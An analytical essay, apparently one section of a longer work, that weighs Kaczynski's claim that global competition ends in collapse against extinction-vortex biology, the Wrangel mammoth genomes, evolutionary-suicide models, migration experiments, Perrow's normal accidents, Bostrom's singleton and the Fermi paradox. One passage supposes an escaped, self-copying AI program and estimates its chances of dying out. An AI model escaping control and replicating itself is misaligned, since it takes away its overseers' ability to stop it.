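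Small populations also produce fewer useful mutations. Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026), in *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*, call this mutational drought and compare it with meltdown. In their main example, each individual has two new harmful mutations on average, and useful ones are a thousand times rarer. Useful mutations can make up for the harmful ones only if the population is larger than about 3,700. In a stable environment, drought is almost as important as meltdown for a population near that size. If the environment changes at a rate that would lower fitness by 10% over about 6,000 generations, that threshold rises to about 4,700 and drought becomes the greater danger.

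A population below the critical size may still last a long time. Near that size, the harmful mutations in this example would take almost 4,000 generations to lower fitness by 10%, even if no beneficial mutations offset them. A much smaller population would decline faster.

These problems can reinforce one another in what biologists call an extinction vortex. A chance run of deaths leads to more inbreeding, which lowers the birth rate, and animals that are few and scattered may fail to find mates. Tremblay illustrates this with two simulations that use the same random shocks. In the first, the growth rate does not depend on population size, and a population that has become small can be expected to recover. In the second, growth weakens as the population shrinks, and the expected path from the same starting point leads to zero.

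### The last mammoths

About 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut Wrangel Island off from Siberia and trapped the last known population of woolly mammoths there. Marianne Dehasque, Love Dalén and colleagues analysed 21 mammoth genomes spanning 50,000 years, 14 from the island and seven from the earlier mainland population. *Last surviving woolly mammoths were inbred but not doomed to extinction* (2024) summarises their results. At most eight animals founded the island population, which grew to 200 to 300 within 20 generations and survived for 6,000 years.

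The founders were lucky to survive the first few generations. A population has to increase by about 19% per generation to grow from eight to 250 in 20 generations. In the basic model, a population of eight with that growth rate still has about a one in four chance of dying out.

The bottleneck left the island mammoths with little variation in a group of genes important to the immune system, and mildly harmful mutations accumulated almost until the mammoths died out. According to Stockholm University's *New genetic study reveals the woolly mammoths' journey towards extinction*, the effects of inbreeding persisted for hundreds of generations.

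The researchers still doubt that genetic decline killed the mammoths. The most harmful mutations became rarer, because animals that carried them died or failed to breed. Genetic variation fell so slowly that the population must have been fairly stable, with about 300 breeding animals until a few generations before the extinction. Genetic decline should have reduced their numbers gradually, so Dehasque and Dalén suspect a sudden cause. In Advanced Science News' *Woolly mammoths were inbred but this didn't lead to population collapse*, Dehasque suggests a disease, a large fire or one or two years of poor food supply.

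The study has no genomes from the mammoths' last 300 years. Vincent Lynch, a biologist who was not involved in it, told Science News for *The last woolly mammoths offer new clues* that the study is really good evidence against mutational meltdown but does not rule it out completely. Even mild mutations could have left the animals less able to survive a disease or a change in climate. *Genome Shows no Recent Inbreeding in Near-Extinction Woolly Rhinoceros Sample* similarly found no sign of recent inbreeding in a woolly rhinoceros that lived shortly before its species disappeared.

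The Wrangel mammoths are not a typical small population, because the last mammoths were bound to be the ones that lasted longest. But they show that a few hundred large animals can survive for thousands of years even when selection among them is too weak to remove mild defects. So even if Kaczynski is right that selection among global systems is inefficient, it does not follow that those systems will soon die out.

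### Which of these dangers affect states, companies and AI systems

Chance failures matter in any small group, whether its members are organisms or machines. The basic model also applies to a self-copying AI program that has just escaped. If each copy leaves 1.1 working copies on average, an outbreak that starts with one copy has a 91% chance of dying out, while one that starts with a hundred will almost certainly continue.

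But the failure of an organisation is often less final than the death of an animal. The Soviet Union's collapse increased the number of states by leaving 15 in its place, and a bankrupt company's factories can go to a buyer. Large systems are more like mammoths in how slowly they can be replaced, since a new superpower may take generations to develop. If systems fail faster than others can grow to replace them, their numbers will fall, as happened in the hunting example.

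Inbreeding has no real counterpart in AI models. The harm it does depends on each animal having two versions of a gene, one of which can hide a fault in the other. An AI model has one set of weights, and a fault in them affects every copy of the model, whether or not closely related models exist.

Meltdown is also unlikely for software, because developers can restore a saved version. States and companies have no such backup. When experienced officials retire, a ministry can lose knowledge that nobody wrote down, and the damage may build up over decades. But a ministry can hire experts from elsewhere or copy a foreign rule, whereas an animal cannot get a healthy gene from another species.

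Backups are less useful against a shortage of new variants. A saved program stays the same while attackers and customers' needs change, and restoring it may also restore the flaw that caused the failure. Developers therefore have to keep finding improvements, although they don't need many competitors to do so.

Tremblay points out that a population can be beyond saving while adults are still alive, if too few of their young survive to replace them. Similarly, many AI systems could keep running after the last factory able to make their chips had closed. They would appear to be thriving until the hardware wore out, and then their backups would have nothing to run on.

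Whether a vortex can develop depends on how one system's failure affects the others. When a company fails, its rivals often gain its customers and become stronger. But when a bank fails while owing money to other banks, it weakens them. Among 20 banks that owe one another money, each failure therefore makes the next more likely.

Loss of variation is probably the biological danger that best applies to large systems. Unrelated companies can still depend on the same supplier, run the same software or copy the same design. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including those of competing airlines and banks. Unlike animals killed by a disease, the computers could be repaired, and technicians got most of them working again within days.

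### Independent and shared failures

Suppose there are 20 systems, each with a 5% chance of failing in any year, and nobody replaces those that fail. An average of one system fails in the first year, whether the risks are independent or a single danger threatens them all. But the chance of losing every system is very different:

| Time | Chance that none are left, independent risks | Chance that none are left, fully shared risk |
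|---|---|---|
| 1 year | practically zero | 5% |
| 20 years | 0.01% | 64% |
| 50 years | 20% | 92% |
| 100 years | 89% | 99.4% |

The chance of having lost them all reaches one half after about 66 years if the risks are independent, but after less than 14 years if the risk is shared.

Replacement makes the difference much larger. If new systems replace failed ones within a year, independent failures eliminate the group only if all 20 systems fail in the same year, which is so unlikely that we can ignore it. Even for a group of three, the chance is only one in 8,000 each year. A shared failure still has a 5% chance each year of destroying every system, leaving nothing to rebuild from.

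Real systems would face both independent and shared dangers. Suppose that 4.5 percentage points of the 5% are independent and the other half point comes from a danger that would destroy every system at once. If lost systems are replaced promptly, the chance of losing the whole group within a century is about 39%, almost entirely because of that half point. The chance would be about the same with 2,000 systems instead of 20. Once a group has a few members, adding more does little to protect it except against dangers that strike members separately.

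The most dangerous thing the Wrangel mammoths had in common may therefore have been that they all lived on one island. A fire or disease that reached one part of the island could have affected all of them, while a mainland population spread over thousands of kilometres would probably have had survivors.

Kaczynski makes a better argument about shared failure elsewhere in the essay than in the footnote. According to research he cites on industrial accidents, catastrophic breakdowns are most likely in systems that are highly complex and so tightly linked that trouble in one part quickly spreads to the others. If the modern world is like that, as he believes, thousands of closely connected companies could be in more danger than 20 states that could each manage alone.

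Competition may encourage companies to expose themselves to the same risks. If one supplier is cheaper than the rest, every company has a reason to use it. A company that fails alone loses customers to its rivals, but if they all fail together, customers have no rival to switch to, so selection does little to remove a weakness that every competitor has. A company with a different supplier would do very well after a shared failure, but it has to survive the higher costs until then. Regulators could remove this disadvantage by requiring every company to keep an alternative supplier.

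## Whether competition on a global scale ends in collapse

A company with its own supplier can keep working when its rivals' supplier fails. Kaczynski thinks global competitors no longer have anything separate to fall back on, because the damage they do spreads everywhere through fast transport and communication.

Global competition could end in collapse if selection favours competitors that ruin a resource they all need, or if a breakdown in one part of a connected world spreads to the rest. Biologists have studied the first possibility in models and laboratory populations, and sociologists have studied the second in power stations and on aircraft carriers.

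### Evolutionary suicide

Selection sometimes favours traits that drive a population extinct, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, describe a simple model in which consumers live on a resource, much as grazing animals live on grass. If N is the density of grass, C the density of animals and s the intensity with which each animal grazes, one version of the model is

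dN/dt = N·(18N/(1 + N) − 1 − 8N) − s·N·C

dC/dt = 0.9·s·N·C − (0.1 + 6C)·C

Without animals, the grass settles at a density of 1. It reproduces poorly when sparse, so it dies out if its density falls below 0.125. The animals turn what they eat into offspring and die faster when crowded.

A rare variant that grazes with intensity s′ multiplies at the rate 0.9·s′·N − 0.1 − 6C. This rate rises with s′ whatever the other animals do, so selection always favours heavier grazing. Solving the equations gives these stable densities:

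| Grazing intensity (s) | Grass (N) | Animals (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 4.28 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The grass supports more animals as grazing intensity rises to about 3, and fewer above that. The heaviest grazers still leave more offspring than the rest, so the intensity keeps rising. Just above 4.28, the animals eat the grass faster than it can grow back, so it disappears and they starve. Kaczynski's forest kingdoms ruin themselves in the same way.

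Theory predicts collapse only under certain conditions. One is that taking more must keep benefiting each competitor until the resource collapses. If heavy grazing also exhausted the animals, so that each did best at an intensity of 3.5, selection would not favor grazing above that level and the grass would survive.

Evolutionary suicide also requires a sudden collapse. The mathematician Mats Gyllenberg explains that it cannot happen if the population would shrink gradually to zero as the trait changed. Just before extinction, such a population would be so small that its members faced almost no competition. A variant with a trait past the extinction point could not sustain itself even in those conditions, so it would not spread. Evolutionary suicide therefore happens to populations that are still fairly large.

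Kaczynski doesn't discuss this condition, and not every resource meets it. A fish stock can crash and fail to recover, but oil usually becomes more expensive as it runs short, so its users have a reason to find substitutes before it is gone.

Warning signs may also precede a collapse. In the version above, the animals become scarcer before the collapse, and Parvinen and Dieckmann point out that a manager could notice the decline. If the animals compete only for grass and don't harm one another directly, their numbers swing more and more widely before the collapse, which comes at an intensity of only 0.224.

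Nobody knows how often evolutionary suicide happens in nature. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, distinguish collapsing tragedies, in which selfish competition destroys a shared resource completely, from component tragedies, in which it only makes everyone worse off. Trees are an example of a component tragedy. Each gains by outgrowing its neighbours, so they all put energy into trunks they wouldn't need if they all stayed short, but the forest survives. Some strains of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* can cause a collapse. They produce spores without helping to build the structure that releases them, and they can take over a population and drive it extinct.

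Most of the cases that Rankin and colleagues list stop short of collapse or show no tragedy at all. They add that collapses are hard to observe because the population disappears, so their list probably understates how common collapse is. They also describe several things that can stop the escalation, including punishment, kinship and diminishing returns. An animal with an enormous territory, for instance, gains little from enlarging it because it can't reach all the food. Power may not have such a limit, since a state can use what it gains from one conquest to prepare for the next.

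### Experiments on how far competitors can spread

Distance can also protect a resource. If greedy competitors exhaust their own area and cannot leave it, they die out while restrained ones survive elsewhere. Kaczynski's claim implies that this protection should disappear when competitors can travel anywhere.

In 2006, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested the effect of migration on T4, a virus that kills *E. coli* bacteria. They divided the viruses and bacteria into large networks of small populations. In some networks migrants moved only between neighbouring populations, and in others they could move between any two. Rapacious viruses outcompeted prudent ones for the same bacteria, although prudent viruses were more productive on their own. Prudent viruses dominated when migration was local, and rapacious ones evolved when it was unrestricted.

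A follow-up experiment, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens*, found that mutations at a single location in the virus's DNA were enough to make it more virulent and to explain why better competitors were less productive. The mutants entered and left bacteria quickly, so they wiped out their hosts sooner. This fits the point that restraint is easier to lose than to develop.

In *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, Nahum, Harding and Kerr studied three strains of bacteria. The first poisoned the second, the second outgrew the third, and the third resisted the poison and outgrew the first. If the resistant strain grew too fast, it would suppress the poisoner, and the second strain could then overrun the resistant one. They grew the bacteria in 96-well plates and moved some to fresh wells every 12 hours. The resistant bacteria evolved the most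 restraint when all three strains were present and migrants reached only neighbouring wells.

When migrants could reach any well, all three strains also lasted until the end of the experiment. But in Nahum and colleagues' simulations, communities with unrestricted migration tended to lose strains over longer periods, such as 100 transfers. Wider migration therefore removed restraint well before it eliminated any strain.

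Rauch and Bar-Yam (2006), in *Long-range interactions and evolutionary stability in a predator-prey system*, measured how much long-distance travel a population can tolerate. They simulated predators and prey on a grid of up to 250 by 250 cells. Prey spread into empty neighbouring cells, and predators into neighbouring cells that contained prey. Predators eventually used up the prey in their own cell and died. Some predator offspring spread slightly faster or slower than their parents.

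When predators could reach only neighbouring cells, greedy lines kept arising, exhausted their patches and disappeared, while more moderate lines survived elsewhere. Rauch, Sayama and Bar-Yam (2002), in *Relationship between measures of fitness and time scale in evolution*, had found the same pattern in a similar model, where the descendants of mutants that reproduced fastest at first eventually died out. In a divided world, then, selection can favour a trait in the short term but work against it in the long term. This is consistent with Kaczynski's Proposition 2, which applies only to the short term.

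Rauch and Bar-Yam then replaced some of the links between neighbouring cells with links to random cells and ran the simulation for 100,000 generations. Predators and prey coexisted as long as the proportion of random links stayed below a threshold. Above it, greedy predators reached new prey before exhausting their own and replaced the moderate predators everywhere. They then destroyed most or all of the prey and died out.

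The share of long-distance links needed to cause extinction varied widely. With a typical rate of prey depletion, this threshold was 0.1% if prey had a 5% chance per step of spreading into an empty neighbouring cell, and 45% if that chance was 20%. The lowest threshold across all the settings was 0.01%, while one combination of slow depletion and fast regrowth had no threshold because it remained stable however thoroughly the population mixed. The threshold also fell as patches of prey became larger, dropping to about an eighth when patch size quadrupled.

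These results support Kaczynski's claim that worldwide reach can turn overexploitation from a local failure into a general one. The change can be abrupt. Rauch and Bar-Yam warn that a system that already has many long-distance links may collapse after adding a few more. But the results don't support his view that disaster is nearly certain, since the outcome depends on how fast the resource recovers and how fast competitors use it up.

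Other research supports the general tendency but finds exceptions. According to the review *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, theorists broadly agree that parasites become more harmful when populations are better connected. But in a simulation from *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, cooperation won even with worldwide migration when the advantage of cheating was small. This resembles the earlier finding that selection is unlikely to eliminate restraint that is only slightly disadvantageous.

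Confinement doesn't always produce restraint either. In *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017) let viruses compete in 24 networks of 12 wells for about 20 viral generations. Where bacteria were scarce, the winning viruses killed their hosts in about 28 minutes, compared with 31 minutes for viruses that had plenty of hosts and no rival strain in their well. Scarcity could make competitors in a region more ruthless even if the region were cut off from the rest of the world. However, the fast killers also spread less well to new hosts, so they did not pose the same danger as the ruthless viruses in Kerr's experiment.

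None of this research tests the claim about small numbers. The grids and wells contained very large populations, and greedy competitors took over because selection was strong. The competitors also could not communicate, make agreements or foresee a shortage. Global connections let a company exploit a distant forest, but they also let other people see satellite pictures of the damage. The models include only the first effect.

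### Hanson's objections

In *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory*, Hanson objects that most large competitors we know of spend a lot preparing for rare disasters, although Kaczynski's argument implies that rivals should have eliminated them for doing so. For example, insurers hold reserves against hurricanes, and governments maintain flood defences and vaccine stocks.

This is good evidence against the strong claim that competition rules out all precautions. But governments require many of them, including insurers' reserves, so every company in a country has to take them. No authority can make superpowers do this. States do pay for large armies without such a requirement, but an army also gives a state immediate power over its rivals. Kaczynski's argument implies that precautions will be too small when they protect everyone and give no advantage to whoever takes them, as with cuts in carbon emissions.

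Hanson also points out that the world economy has had global links for centuries and has grown enormously without ever shrinking by half. A total collapse would require at least 30 halvings, enough to reduce eight billion people to about eight.

The historical record suggests that ordinary shocks, such as financial crises, are unlikely to grow into total collapse. It is weaker evidence about new dangers, because nobody could have destroyed the world's major cities in a day before the middle of the twentieth century. A fatal war could also come without smaller declines to warn of it. In Rauch and Bar-Yam's model, a population could last 100,000 generations with a certain number of long-distance links and then die out after a small increase in that number.

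Hanson's argument is about human extinction, so it does not cover an economic collapse that people survived. That is fair as a reply to Kaczynski, who expects an unchecked technological system to leave perhaps only some of the simplest organisms alive. But killing 90% of the world's people would mean halving the population only a little over three times, so Hanson's argument does not rule out disasters far worse than any in history.

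His last objection is that he knows of no tests that support Kaczynski's claim, though it should be easy to test in small, complex systems of competitors. The virus experiments and predator-prey simulations, published years before *Anti-Tech Revolution*, partly answer this. They show that greater reach can favour greed and, in the simulations, cause extinction. They don't test whether the same would happen with a few complex organisations that can plan.

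Experiments with people come closer to that. Rankin and colleagues mention games in which players could contribute to protecting the climate. Players invested in the common good when they could contribute publicly and so improve their reputations. The groups and stakes were small, but the players used an ability that viruses lack to avoid a collapse.

### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

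Kaczynski's argument from industrial accidents doesn't depend on selection. His source is a 2011 magazine article about toxic bonds and nuclear power stations, but the idea that complex, tightly linked systems are prone to catastrophic breakdowns comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984).

Perrow called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its operators neither expect nor see. He called it tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few substitutes when something goes wrong. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because one department can do very badly for a year without stopping the others. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

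His main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pumps that supplied cooling water stopped, and a relief valve opened as it should but then failed to close. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Other instruments suggested that the reactor held too much water, so the operators cut the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, although none of these faults would have been very serious alone.

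Perrow concluded that such accidents are inevitable in systems of this type, even if rare. Adding safety devices makes the system more complex. Operators also need freedom to deal with surprises, but tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions immediately, and he thought no organisation could do both.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, disagreed with Perrow. They studied air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, which handle dangerous, fast-moving operations with very few serious accidents. On the carriers, officers gave orders in the usual way during routine work, but at busy moments authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. This suggests that Perrow's dilemma has at least a partial solution.

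In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and raised the alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin ordered nuclear-armed fighters to launch, but someone stopped them before they took off. The incident shows how trivial faults can combine to create a serious danger, though people caught this one in time.

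The sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticized Perrow's theory on different grounds, arguing that its terms are too vague to measure and that it explains few accidents. Even Three Mile Island may have been preventable. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the operators there had made a similar mistake, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Perrow himself thought that most accidents have simpler causes, such as the failure of a single part.

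The world economy is complex, but it is less tightly coupled than a reactor. When a container ship blocked the Suez Canal for six days in 2021, hundreds of ships waited and others sailed around Africa. Deliveries were late, but companies had inventory and could buy from elsewhere. Electricity grids and financial markets have much less slack, and a breakdown can spread through them within minutes.

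Close links can also prevent failures. Suppose ten banks each have reserves of 20 and share all losses equally. If one loses 100, each pays 10 and they all survive, although the bank that took the loss would have failed alone. If one loses 300, each pays 30 and they all fail. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi found a similar pattern in a 2015 model of banks that owe one another money. Tighter links can therefore produce a long calm and still make a total failure more likely, so neither side can settle the question by counting small crises.

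### A single world authority

If competition between global systems is the danger, one remedy is a single authority over all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It would be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. It could be a world government, an AI system or a set of global rules with effective enforcement.

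Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) recommends a singleton to guard against a danger other than collapse. He worries that competition among minds that can copy themselves might run smoothly but favour those that do nothing but work, until play, art and perhaps even consciousness disappeared. A singleton could tax the most ruthless competitors and support the others. In the grazing model, an authority that took away whatever an animal gained by grazing above an intensity of 3 would remove the advantage of grazing harder and preserve the grass.

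Kaczynski expects any such peace to fail through its own complexity, quarrels among its members or the rise of new challengers. Bostrom's definition of a singleton rules out the last two, because an authority that could not suppress its challengers would not qualify. The definition does not settle whether anyone could create a singleton, though Bostrom suggests that better surveillance and communication would help.

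Countries are the closest test we have of how factions would compete within a world state. New Zealand faces no imminent invasion, and its companies, regions and political parties compete fiercely, but the police and courts keep the competition from becoming violent. So factions do not always fight without restraint when there is no outside threat. But other countries have had civil wars, and a world state would have no neighbours to take in refugees or help it rebuild.

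New challengers could also be very small. In a note, Kaczynski warns that amateurs might create, by accident or deliberately, a self-replicating organism or machine that spreads over the world. The equipment would be much cheaper than what a nuclear weapon requires. If 100,000 amateurs each had a one in a million chance of causing such a disaster in a year, the total risk would be about 10% a year. This danger does not depend on global competition. It strengthens the case for an authority that can watch small groups, but that authority would need to watch a great many people.

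A singleton would end wars between great powers, but its own mistakes would affect everyone. Nobody knows the actual risks, but if rival powers had a 0.5% chance each year of destroying civilisation, civilisation would have about a 61% chance of surviving a century. A singleton with a 0.1% annual risk would raise this to 90%, while one with a 1% annual risk would lower it to 37%. Bostrom also accepts that a bad singleton might be impossible to remove, and a race to establish one could start the war it was meant to prevent.

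Hanson suggests the opposite remedy. If Kaczynski's theory were true, he writes, it would be better to divide the world into about a dozen mostly isolated regions than to bring civilisation down. The migration experiments give this idea some support, since local limits on travel were enough to preserve restraint. In most of Rauch and Bar-Yam's simulations, restraint survived some long-distance links, provided they stayed below a threshold. But separation would not stop missiles or greenhouse gases, and a region might gain wealth and power by breaking the rules and trading. This remedy would therefore also need a limited form of world authority to enforce the isolation.

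### The Fermi paradox

Kaczynski thinks his theory explains the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations when there should apparently be many. He quotes Ray Kurzweil's objection that self-destruction might explain the silence of a few civilisations but could hardly have happened to all of them. Kaczynski replies that this would be right if self-destruction were a matter of chance, but not if the same process leads every advanced civilisation to ruin.

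The reply is logically sound, but the process would have to be extremely reliable. If a thousand civilisations had arisen and 99% destroyed themselves, ten would remain. The process would also have to destroy civilisations before they did anything that astronomers on Earth could still detect. Astronomers have searched only a tiny fraction of the possible stars and radio frequencies, so they may have missed signals.

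The absence of visible alien civilisations may also need no explanation. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord examined the usual calculation of how many civilisations there should be. It multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form, the share of suitable planets on which life begins and how long civilisations send out signals. People often use one best guess for each factor and treat the answer as what we should expect to see. But scientists are extremely uncertain about some of these factors, especially how often life begins.

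Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the mistake with nine unknown factors. If each is exactly 0.1, the chance of a civilisation arising around a given star is one in a billion. A galaxy with 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is practically zero. But if each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average number of civilisations is still 100, while the chance of an empty galaxy is about 21%. A few combinations of high values produce huge numbers of civilisations and pull up the average.

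"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses the actual range of scientific uncertainty and takes into account that we have detected no alien civilisations. It puts the chance that we are alone at between 53% and 99.6% for our galaxy, and between 39% and 85% for the whole observable universe. These figures depend on difficult judgements about the origin of life, but the paper's criticism of the usual calculation does not.

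The possibility that no other civilisations ever arose greatly weakens the silence as evidence for Kaczynski's theory. Suppose we gave his theory a 10% chance before considering the silence. If we were 99% sure that many other civilisations had arisen, and that at least one would be visible unless they all destroyed themselves, the silence would raise that chance to about 92%. If there were an even chance that no others had arisen, it would rise only to about 18%. In a note, Kaczynski calls the estimate of billions of civilisations within range wildly overoptimistic. He still thinks that finding none needs an explanation, but his theory has less to explain if few existed.

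Civilisations that spread to other stars are also a problem for his theory. A message takes more than four years to travel from the Sun to the nearest other star, so by his Proposition 4 no single system could manage settlements around both. The settlements would be as separate as distant kingdoms once were, and the collapse of one would not bring down the other. His explanation therefore works only if practically every civilisation destroys itself before settling a second star.
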